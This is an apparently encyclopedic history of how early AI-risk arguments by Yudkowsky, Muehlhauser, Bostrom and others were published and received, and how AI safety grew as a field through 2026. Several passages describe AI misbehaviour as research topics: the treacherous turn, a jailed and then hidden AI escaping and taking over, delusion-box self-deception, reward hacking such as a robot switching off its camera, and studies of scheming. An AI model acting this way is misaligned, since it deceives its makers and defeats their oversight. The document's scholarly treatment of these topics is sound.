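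Much of Muehlhauser's practical advice was about vocabulary. In a 2004 web document, Yudkowsky had proposed that a machine should act on people's "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He explained "volition" with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wrongly thinks the diamond is in box A will choose A, but their volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to choose box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for this, and would say that the person wants the diamond as an end but has picked the wrong means.

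Yudkowsky had also used "extrapolation" for a different process, in which people's ends change as they grow wiser. Muehlhauser thought conflating the two would keep such a paper out of a good journal. The distinction matters because telling someone where the diamond is helps them get what they already want, while a machine that predicts how their ends would change might give them something they would now reject. Doing that would need a separate justification.

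One reader suggested that after publishing an academic paper, the author would have to write another essay for anyone who wanted to understand the idea. Another replied that academic philosophy doesn't have to be full of jargon, and that the best of it is only as technical as it needs to be.

### The case against

Muehlhauser changed his mind within weeks, after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area and talking to people at the institute. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011), he wrote that web publications by the institute (SIAI) had attracted more attention than their printed counterparts. He added that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, that reviewers could be biased or averse to novelty, and that it was easier to influence established academics, as Carl Shulman had been doing.

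A reader asked why the first point was a reason not to publish, since Bostrom put preprints on his website and presumably published them afterwards. Another found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in the 2008 Oxford book already had more citations than his much older web tutorial on Bayesian reasoning. Google Scholar mostly measures academic attention, but academics were the people Muehlhauser had hoped to reach in March. There was also evidence that self-published work could reach academics. A philosophy dissertation at Rutgers credited *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had published itself, as one of its three inspirations, along with works by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls.

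The most detailed reply defended refereeing. Its author had found that referees' criticisms often turn a fairly good paper into a very good one. Referees also check that authors have not misdescribed opposing views or cited only the literature that supports their case. Readers from other fields need this check because, unlike specialists, they cannot do it themselves.

Somebody answered by citing Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in preprints he posted online in 2002 and 2003 and did not send to a journal. But other mathematicians checked his argument and published detailed versions of it. An argument about superintelligence is harder to check than a proof, so its author needs outside critics more than Perelman did.

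Muehlhauser gave a longer version of his case in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* in December 2011. He added that much of the work on an article is "tweaking" after its author has written up the core ideas, and that publication takes four months to two years. He estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers that were conceptually finished and only needed someone to write them.

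If each of five papers had to wait for the previous one to appear, such delays would total 20 months to 10 years. But researchers who post their drafts don't have to wait, and the institute already posted its drafts.

Muehlhauser's model of fast research was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people posted roughly 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably solved a harder version of the problem. Muehlhauser said that the institute had done something similar, though more slowly, when Yudkowsky blogged about open problems in decision theory and readers proposed solutions.

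The example supports open discussion, but it isn't evidence against journals, because the Polymath participants later published their proof in one. Not publishing its decision theory in a journal had hurt the institute. According to Shulman, Chalmers thought this work was a major advance but was frustrated that nobody had communicated it more actively to academic philosophers and decision theorists.

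In the video, Muehlhauser listed four of his March reasons for publishing in journals but left out criticism from outsiders. His arguments against journals had not addressed that reason. Readers of the institute's blogs could also criticise its arguments, but most of them already took its concerns seriously.

### A second change of mind

In 2012 Alyssa Vance argued on LessWrong that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. Among her eleven complaints were that journals were slow, that most charged outsiders $30 or more for an article, and that hardly anyone read them. She also complained that academia selected for conformity and that reviewers who could see an author's name favoured people from prestigious universities. She could not remember a paper ever convincing her of an informal philosophical argument. She contrasted journals with LessWrong, where Karnofsky had posted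 his long critique of the institute and Yudkowsky had replied within about three weeks.

Muehlhauser replied on 20 June that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. He accepted that papers were a poor place for discussion. He had just spent three hours talking about Friendly AI with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and Paul Christiano, and they had covered more than a 20-page paper could. But he said nobody was using papers for that purpose. The institute published them to interest busy people who used peer review as a filter, to avoid repeating the same explanations, to gain some credibility, and to show that it could do serious research.

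He had also found that writing papers forced him to be clearer. He said that people who read the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check. As for delay and cost, the institute put its papers on its own website, usually when it finished writing them.

Vance asked who had come to the subject through papers. Muehlhauser named two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had read Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste", but said he didn't yet have permission to name others. She also suggested writing well-organised blog posts with citations. Muehlhauser replied that this took more work than she thought and that Yudkowsky found it very difficult. He said that anyone who had done it might as well turn the result into a paper.

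Another participant thought Yudkowsky would become a better scholar if he had to credit the work he drew on and keep up with the literature. When Vance complained that papers begin with a conclusion and then argue for it, others pointed out that authors usually write the abstract last.

Vance was right about speed, and her question about recruits got only a weak answer. But posting preprints dealt with most of the practical complaints, and Muehlhauser limited the time he gave to journals. He refused to spend 30 hours on revisions that did not improve a paper, which he could do more easily than an academic because nobody at the institute needed a publication to get tenure.

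### The Springer collection

Eden and colleagues had asked economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and futurists to explain what they meant by a singularity and how anyone could test the idea. They wanted a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". The resulting book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, is copyrighted 2012, but MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013) did not announce it until April 2013, after the institute had changed its name.

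The institute's researchers and associates wrote four of the 20 chapters. Muehlhauser co-wrote two of them, and Yudkowsky contributed a shortened version of his 2008 chapter. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate, wrote about the mistake of expecting machine minds to resemble human ones. In another chapter, the economist James Miller argued that a business able to build a superintelligence might have financial reasons to make it unfriendly.

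The editors gave the last part of the book to sceptics. Theodore Modis, for instance, argued that technological growth follows an S-shaped curve, on which growth looks exponential early on and later levels off. In the standard version of this curve, something that has reached 1% of its ceiling is still growing at 99% of its original percentage rate, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. This is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations like Ray Kurzweil's, but it weakens Good's argument less, because that argument doesn't start from a trend.

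The book also printed 21 signed responses to 17 of the chapters, most of them no more than two pages long. Some of the critics were familiar, including Vinge, who wrote three responses, and Hanson, who wrote two. Others came from machine ethics, a field that Muehlhauser had complained was not reading the institute's work. The philosopher Colin Allen responded to Yudkowsky, and he and Wendell Wallach responded together to Omohundro. A list under Muehlhauser's March 2011 post had named both Allen and Wallach as leading researchers in machine ethics.

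### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would be enormously beneficial.

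They defined intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was not AI in their sense because it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science. They also did not assume that computers would keep getting faster at the same rate or that AI progress would accelerate, unlike Kurzweil, whose forecast depends on such trends.

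Instead, they argued that several routes lead to AI. Researchers might copy a brain or invent intelligent software by any of several methods. People tend to underestimate the chance of an event that can happen in many ways. If there were four independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. But the routes to AI are not independent, because most of them will fail together if intelligence turns out to need far more computing power than people expect.

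In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon considered several ways to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had a poor record of predicting it, and faster hardware would not be enough if nobody knew how to write the software. They suggested that the decades of failure since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, were strong evidence that AI would not arrive in the next minute, good evidence that it would not arrive in the next year, and significant but far from conclusive evidence that it would not arrive in the next few decades.

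One simple model of this kind assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After *n* years of failure, the probability of success within the next *k* years is *k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1). The table applies this rule from 2012. The last column adds 100 years of failure to *n*, to represent someone who starts out more pessimistic.

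| Success within | 56 years of failure | 156 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 15% | 6% |
| 88 years (by 2100) | 61% | 36% |

The starting assumption makes a large difference, and nothing in the history of AI research shows which assumption is right. Both columns still fit the phrase "a substantial chance", which is enough to support the first claim.

For the second claim, they listed the advantages a digital mind might have over a brain. It could run on more and faster hardware, copy itself, and edit its own code. For the third, they relied on Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning about goals that are useful for almost any purpose. They recommended speeding up safety work relative to work on making AI more capable, and preferred machines with a transparent design and clearly defined utility function.

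Hanson objected in the book that none of this was really about AI. He wrote that as humanity's power has grown faster, its values have changed faster too. People who live through more change are more likely to share the world with stronger, younger generations whose values they dislike. In his view, it makes little difference whether these descendants are machines or flesh. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. A LessWrong user later reposted his response as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*.

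He read Muehlhauser and Salamon as wanting to slow the growth of their descendants' abilities until they could control those descendants' values completely. He called people with this aim "value totalitarians". The plan would work only if every team building AI agreed to use good values, or if the first successful team stopped all the others. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the power it would require, but he accepted that it deserved to be among the options.

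The person who reposted the response thought Muehlhauser and Salamon would reject this description. The reposter noted that people can call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their "child", but that this is no reason to treat it like one. They also argued that a designer has to give a machine some values, and that choosing friendly ones is no more like brainwashing than choosing unfriendly ones.

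Hanson's comparison leaves out why parents have even modest success. Children have the same kind of brain as their parents and grow up in the same society, so they start with most of their parents' values. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a machine would start with none of them. But Hanson identified a real problem with the proposal. A group powerful enough to stop every other AI project would be dangerous even if its own machine worked as intended.

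The review of this chapter is better documented than that of most of the others. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser described the chapter as under peer review for the book and invited comments from the forum. He had already posted parts of an earlier draft, and said that he and Salamon had used much of the feedback. They dropped one paragraph partly because they had not had time to check it. He later said that the reviewers of his two chapters had made some useless comments, which he ignored, and some useful ones, which significantly improved the papers.

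### From a blog post about wishes to a book chapter

In November 2007 Yudkowsky published a blog post about a device that can bring about any outcome its user can specify exactly. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky argued that no short addition to the wish would make it safe, because the user cares about too many things to list.

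Muehlhauser mentioned Yudkowsky's claim about the complexity of wishes in his March 2011 advice. He thought neuroscience supported it, but that a journal would expect an author to cite the research instead of appealing to readers' intuitions. He then followed this advice in "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", the chapter he wrote with Louie Helm. They began with the danger that a self-improving machine might become too powerful for anyone to stop. One proposed solution is to program the machine to want what people want, but they argued that nobody knows how to specify what people want.

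Muehlhauser and Helm replaced the device with an immensely powerful genie that takes its instructions literally. It will return in fifty years, when humanity must give it a set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe. The two authors then tested theories from moral philosophy as instructions. If the genie is told to maximise pleasure, it might turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure for its size. If it is told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.

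They also cited evidence that people do not know their own values well enough to write them down. In one experiment, Swedish researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Most failed to notice the switch, and many readily explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen.

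The chapter keeps Yudkowsky's basic claim about the complexity of wishes, but where he had relied on one vivid story, it covers several moral theories and draws on research in moral psychology and neuroeconomics. Muehlhauser noted in 2012 that Yudkowsky's 2004 document on extrapolated volition had no citations, although philosophers had discussed the same questions for centuries. The chapter connects the proposal with *ideal preference theories*, according to which what is good for people is what they would want under ideal conditions, such as full information. It recommends these theories as a promising approach.

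The connection also made philosophers' existing objections relevant. David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information might be impossible even in principle. To compare different lives, an ideally informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside. One might be the life of an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of living are open to her. Nobody can know what her life is like from the inside while also knowing all about the alternatives.

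A machine might avoid this by having its model of a person live one life at a time and erasing the model's memories between lives. But somebody would have to decide how to combine the model's reports on each life, and different methods could produce different preferences. Ideal preference theories therefore replace the task of listing human values with that of specifying the right procedure for finding them. The second task may be easier, but a mistake in either would cause harm if a machine followed its instructions literally.

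### Articles in *Topoi* and *Global Policy*

Yampolskiy and Fox also published "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" in a 2013 issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi*. They thought it was a mistake to treat intelligent machines as moral agents with rights, and doubted that restricting a superhuman machine's behaviour could make it safe. They called for a new science of safety engineering that would aim to build machines with human-friendly values and prove that the machines would keep those values as they improved themselves. Engineers would first need to state the values precisely, as they would for the machine-checked proofs Yudkowsky suggested in 2008.

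Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) reached people who worked on public policy. He defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development. AI was one of several examples. His main argument was about the number of future lives at stake. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

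The multiplication is correct, but it gives people who may never exist the same weight as people alive now, which some philosophers reject. The argument also assumes that someone can tell which actions reduce the risk by such a small amount. Suppose a policy has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fiftieth of the benefit of a certain 10⁻⁸ cut, and if the two chances are swapped, the policy does harm in expectation. The argument is much more useful for deciding whether to study existential risks than for choosing between policies whose effects nobody can measure.

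### The conferences of 2011 and 2012

The conferences on artificial general intelligence, where Omohundro had presented his paper on AI drives in 2008, let safety researchers address people trying to build such machines. At the 2011 meeting, on Google's campus in California, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered agents that could use a "delusion box" to alter what they observed. An agent that wants a high reward signal will use the box to show itself one. They argued that agents with most other kinds of goal would do something similar. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

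Daniel Dewey of the Singularity Institute proposed a different remedy at the same meeting. Instead of maximising one fixed utility function, an agent could consider many and learn from experience which is most likely to be the right one:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the action × sum over utility functions of (probability that the function is right, given the outcome × utility of the outcome according to that function)]

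If the agent gives a 70% probability to a function that scores an outcome at 10 and a 30% probability to one that scores it at −100, the outcome's expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23. The agent therefore avoids the outcome, even though the more likely function gives it a positive score. This caution is useful, but designers still have to tell the agent what counts as evidence that a function is right. If they get this wrong, the agent will learn the wrong values and become more confident in them over time.

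The December 2012 meeting took place in Oxford, alongside a separate conference on the impacts and risks of general AI that the Future of Humanity Institute helped to organise. The Singularity Institute awarded a prize for the best safety paper to Bill Hibbard, whose earlier proposal Yudkowsky had used in 2006 as an example of technical failure. Hibbard's paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", addressed problems including the kind of self-deception Ring and Orseau had described. Some papers from the impacts conference later appeared in a journal. The conferences also mattered because they brought together people who had argued for years on mailing lists and had them write down their arguments for reviewers.

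### The turn to mathematics

In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and direct its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. The institute had previously also taught rationality and run the Singularity Summit, but a separate organisation had taken over the teaching and Singularity University had acquired the summit, which left the institute to concentrate on research.

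He had already given many of the reasons in his December 2011 video. He thought the problem of Friendly AI could be broken into smaller technical questions, such as how an agent should make decisions if it can edit its own source code, or how it can keep the same goals as its understanding of the world changes. He thought mathematicians and computer scientists were best able to answer these questions, and the institute lacked them. If someone gave it $100 million, he said, it would probably try to persuade the world's leading mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, then offer jobs to those who agreed.

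In June 2012, Muehlhauser listed the purposes of the institute's papers but did not think to include original research. One LessWrong reader commented in the same discussion that mathematical results were the only way to make real progress towards a provably friendly AI.

One of the first problems came from Yudkowsky's 2008 suggestion that a machine might prove its own modifications safe. Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system T and will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. If the successor also uses T, the machine has to prove in T that everything T proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows why it can't. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T proved that conditional for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

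The machine could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but each successor would then need a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft and described some partial solutions. In another draft that year, Christiano and others showed how a system might assign nearly accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Specialists could check these results, unlike forecasts about superintelligence.

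Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, had already raised a strong objection to relying on such proofs. Cryptographers have been proving systems secure for decades, yet some of their proofs turn out to be wrong, and others are correct but use a definition of "secure" that leaves out a way to attack the system. He expected proofs of friendliness to be more error-prone, because friendliness is harder to define and nobody would have decades to correct the mistakes. The defenders' best answer was that a careful team would stop if it could not show a design to be safe. But even a careful team could go ahead with an unsafe design if it had a convincing proof that used the wrong definition of friendliness.

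## 2014 to 2026: how the papers were read and used

While the institute was turning to mathematics, Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence* (2014), which many later readers would know better than the papers. The book brings together arguments from journals, edited books and web documents in about 260 pages of main text. Oxford University Press published it, as it had the 2008 collection.

### The earlier texts in *Superintelligence*

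Bostrom dropped the word "singularity", which he thought people used in too many senses and had loaded with utopian associations. He also quoted Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine in full, including the condition about control that Chalmers and Awret had left out.

Much of the book covers ground that earlier texts had covered:

| Part of the book | Starts on page | Earlier text on the same subject |
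|---|---|---|
| Box on repeating evolution's work | 25 | Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 commentary on Chalmers |
| Box on a machine that orders DNA by post | 98 | Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter |
| Chapter 7, "The superintelligent will" | 105 | Bostrom's 2012 article of the same name |
| "The treacherous turn" | 116 | A warning in the same article |
| "Boxing methods" | 129 | "Thinking Inside the Box" and Yampolskiy's article, both 2012 |
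| Oracles and tools | 145 | "Thinking Inside the Box" and Karnofsky's 2012 forum post |
| Box on value learning | 194 | Dewey's 2011 conference paper |
| "Coherent extrapolated volition" | 211 | Yudkowsky's 2004 web document |

Chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the same five convergent goals as the 2012 article, in the same order. The chapter is only ten pages long, but the book's case for danger depends on it. A seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology set out the book's reasoning in an argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. Its central claim is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The premises include the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses of 2012, and the claim that an early superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control.

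Chapter 4, on the speed of an intelligence explosion, goes further than the 2012 article. Bostrom treated the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a machine does all its own design work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also doubles each time intelligence does, its intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year. This account is clearer than Chalmers's proportionality thesis because it separates the designer's ability from the difficulty of the task, but nobody had a way to measure either quantity.

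In the preface, Bostrom wrote that many of his points were "probably wrong". He still thought the alternative views were substantially worse, including the common assumption that people could safely ignore superintelligence for now.

It is hard to say what Bostrom's book itself changed, because some of its most influential readers had discussed its subject with him before it was published. In the acknowledgements, he wrote that he had let many of the book's ideas "seep out" into a wider conversation while he was working on it. He thanked Chalmers and seven of the 2012 commentators (Dennett, Hanson, Hutter, Schmidhuber, Shanahan, Shulman and Yampolskiy) for extensive discussions. He also thanked Stuart Russell, the investor Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

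### The journal papers of 2014 and the republished symposium

Vincent Müller edited a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* on the risks of general AI. The issue grew out of the December 2012 impacts conference in Oxford, and Müller had previously edited the issue of *Minds and Machines* containing Bostrom's article. Several contributors had already written on the subject, including Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Armstrong, Sandberg and Ben Goertzel.

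In their article, Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous cases of AI prediction, including the 1956 Dartmouth proposal, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and the 2008 paper on AI drives by Omohundro, whose new article appeared in the same issue. They concluded that experts had generally been overconfident and that explicit models deserved more trust than expert judgement.

András Kornai, another contributor, defended a position close to Kant's, using an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that any agent that acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant every other agent the same right. Kornai reasoned that if this argument is conclusive, a sufficiently rational machine would have to treat people morally. The argument is weakest where it says the agent must claim a right, as Bostrom's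 sand counter shows. The sand counter needs freedom to count, but it can try to keep that freedom without claiming a *right* to it, and then it has no right to extend to anyone else.

Later in 2014 the physics journal *Physica Scripta* published a long survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", which began as a technical report from the institute. They sorted proposed responses into actions by society, external constraints on a machine's behaviour, and machines whose internal design makes them safe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of the literature on existential risk from AI published in *AI and Ethics*, report that Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that blogs, books and commentaries without peer review dominated the debate.

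The survey was useful because an academic who did not want to cite a dozen web pages could cite one journal article that described them. This could also make the proposals on those pages look better vetted than they were, because a referee checks whether a survey describes proposals fairly and can approve it without thinking that any of them would work.

In 2016 Awret's two special issues on Chalmers's article came out as a single book. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who reviewed it for *New Scientist* that November, is quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks as calling it "certainly the best book about the singularity". He evidently didn't believe in the singularity himself, as he described the book's 26 scholars, from 11 disciplines, as "valiantly grappling with ghosts".

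### What citation counts measure

Comparing the chapters, articles and web documents by citation count is complicated because each database counts different things. Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic publications, explains its system in *Cited-by*. Participating publishers must include reference lists when they register new publications, and Crossref uses these lists to link one registered text to another.

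Suppose 100 articles cite a journal article, and another 100 cite a web document with no registered identifier. If the publishers of 80 articles in each group supply their reference lists, the journal article gets a count of 80 and the web document gets zero. These counts don't show which one people read more. Google Scholar, which the institute's supporters used in 2011, covers more of the web but also picks up duplicates and unvetted documents.

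Looking at what authors cite, and for what, can be more informative. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, call Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's 2014 book "canonical". They use both for a timeline of how AI might develop, along with several other texts:

| Stage or event | Source | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI, which is starting to improve itself | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Web document |
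| Hard takeoff, a rise in ability within days or weeks | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Book chapter |
| Treacherous turn, when the AI rebels against its makers | Bostrom, 2014 | Book |
| Jailed AI, which has rebelled but not yet escaped | Yudkowsky, 2002 | Web page |
| Hidden AI, which has escaped but cannot yet take over | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Book chapter |
| Singleton, which has taken over the Earth | Bostrom, 2006 | Journal article |

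Later writers chose what to cite by topic and paid little attention to whether the sources had been peer reviewed. They cited the web page on the AI-box experiments in the same way as an Oxford book. For the treacherous turn, they cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he gave the idea its name, although he had already described it in his 2012 article.

A citation does not show that the citing author used the work correctly. In their manuscript, Turchin and Denkenberger mention Yampolskiy's research on past failures of AI systems but cite Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book instead, and a database would count both citations. Citation counts also don't distinguish critics from supporters, and they miss anyone who read a paper and changed career without publishing. Roytburg and Miller considered citations a noisy, imperfect sign of how people had received an idea, so in their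 2026 conference paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they studied co-authorship instead.

### Whether academic print made the subject respectable

Academic publication alone had not made these arguments respectable in the 1960s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published his warning in the leading journal *Science* in 1960. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, he thought the catastrophe of machines' dominance would come nearer as they became more efficient and operated at a higher psychological level. Good's argument appeared in an academic book series five years later, but neither publication led to a research field.

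The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published at the end of 2009, discussed both Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper from 2008. Students on ordinary AI courses could now read about both arguments. This is the best evidence that publication helped, because an Oxford chapter and a conference paper were easier to justify citing in a textbook than a mailing list. But Russell and Norvig had already mentioned Good's intelligence explosion in an earlier edition, so they did not need the 2008 texts to interest them in the subject.

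Most academics were much slower to take this work seriously. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". The researcher Naomi Saphra compares their reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. If they are right, a decade of journal articles had not changed most academics' minds.

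People who changed their minds often give reasons other than the papers. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped them decide to join the field. Karnofsky, who had criticised the 2012 paper on oracles, changed his mind because he got to know researchers. This mattered a great deal because Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped build, became one of the field's largest funders. Muehlhauser's two examples, Beckstead and Matheny, did come to the subject through a paper, but they are only two people.

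Academics' most common reason for ignoring the arguments about goals and an intelligence explosion was that capable machines were too far away to matter. Progress in deep learning, a method of training large neural networks with many layers, weakened that reason, though it did not prove the arguments. In 2012 a deep-learning network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DeepMind's program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and by 2023 millions of people were using chatbots.

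Funding also grew. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and much of it went to university researchers. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is its main funder, reports that Coefficient has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Grants give academics a reason to work on a subject whether or not a paper has persuaded them, so the growth of research partly reflects the growth of funding.

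Then there was a very influential text that no journal had refereed. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and several colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a preprint. Roytburg and Miller credit it with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical research programme with five problems:

- avoiding negative side effects
- avoiding *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted
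- supervising systems when checking every action would cost too much
- exploring safely
- coping with situations unlike those in training

A cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, for example, might turn off its camera. This is the same kind of failure as Yudkowsky's smiley faces and Eurisko's self-promoting rule, but an engineer can study it in a small program today. The preprint cited *Superintelligence* for the extreme scenarios but set them aside, arguing that people could discuss accidents productively without them. The early papers therefore helped supply the problems, and engineers took them up partly because the preprint had separated them from superintelligence.

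The venues of the later research fit this account. Roytburg and Miller searched twelve machine-learning, language-processing, ethics and security conferences for papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They found 510 from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, although the conferences also grew. Over the full period to 2025, 2,874 papers matched their safety keywords but not their ethics keywords.

Far fewer journal articles continued the older kind of argument. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles on existential or catastrophic risk from AI. They found 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 81 articles after reading. The two searches used different terms and rules, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the field grew mainly through technical conferences.

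### The charge that a small community vouched for itself

Other critics accept that the arguments gained standing but object to how they gained it. The most developed version of this criticism is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in *First Monday*. The paper describes an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The community's ideas came from the study of existential risk and from *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good.

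They examined four activities that they thought support each other: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join a forum, take a job at an AI company, and then write papers that other forum members read. They also point to money, such as the 2022 grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made before his exchange went bankrupt. They argue that anyone judging the community's claims needs to understand how the community combines moral conviction with claims to knowledge.

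This describes well how the ideas spread, and parts of it also fit the earlier period, when the institute's staff wrote papers, organised and sponsored conferences, and awarded prizes. But the description cannot show that the ideas are wrong, because climate scientists and cancer researchers also train students, share funders and read each other's papers. The important question is whether people outside the group have checked its claims.

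Sympathetic editors can also help the critics. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed people behind the special issue in which the article appeared. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, had argued in their introduction that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to limit what computer scientists could publish. They published work that they believed mainstream venues would not welcome, much as the special issues of 2012 and 2014 had published arguments about superintelligence.

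Someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's article on LessWrong, and the post received three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify its main point, the poster apologised, and the other comment was about formatting. Nobody disputed the argument or defended the community against it.

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a narrower criticism. They compared research on AI systems that scheme against their makers with the 1970s research on teaching language to apes, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. Most of the papers reporting scheming, they wrote, came from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon. Their criticism is easier to test than Ahmed's because other researchers can repeat the experiments with better controls.

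Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how inward-looking the field is. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, compared with about half if two groups of equal size paired at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety specialists, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics specialists, so both groups favored their own side.

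The method probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified each author by the keywords in that author's papers, so two people who write all their papers together always receive the same label, whatever they would have written separately. Their statistical tests compare the real network with versions that have shuffled labels or rearranged links, and neither change removes this effect. The data also start in 2020, so they cannot show whether people writing from 2008 to 2013 mostly cited one another.

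Bareis and colleagues think academic form itself can mislead. They argue that putting a number on the chance of catastrophe makes the claim look objective and turns authors into "experts" who can supposedly calculate the future. They found that such estimates were widespread in the 81 articles they studied, and that hardly any of the articles considered what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, ownership and politics.

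The second point also applies to much of the earlier work, although Hanson had complained about the missing economy in 2010. The first applies less well, since Yudkowsky declined to give a probability in 2008. Bareis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the futures in these articles are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories that should have priority in policy. Reading for hidden assumptions let them show that authors had not supported their claims, but they would need evidence about the machines to show that the claims are implausible.

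They chose indexed journals because they expected rigorous peer review, but still found bold predictions with little support, which is their most awkward finding for defenders of publication. They also suspect that critics publish elsewhere, and wonder whether journals that compete for citations might favour sensational claims.

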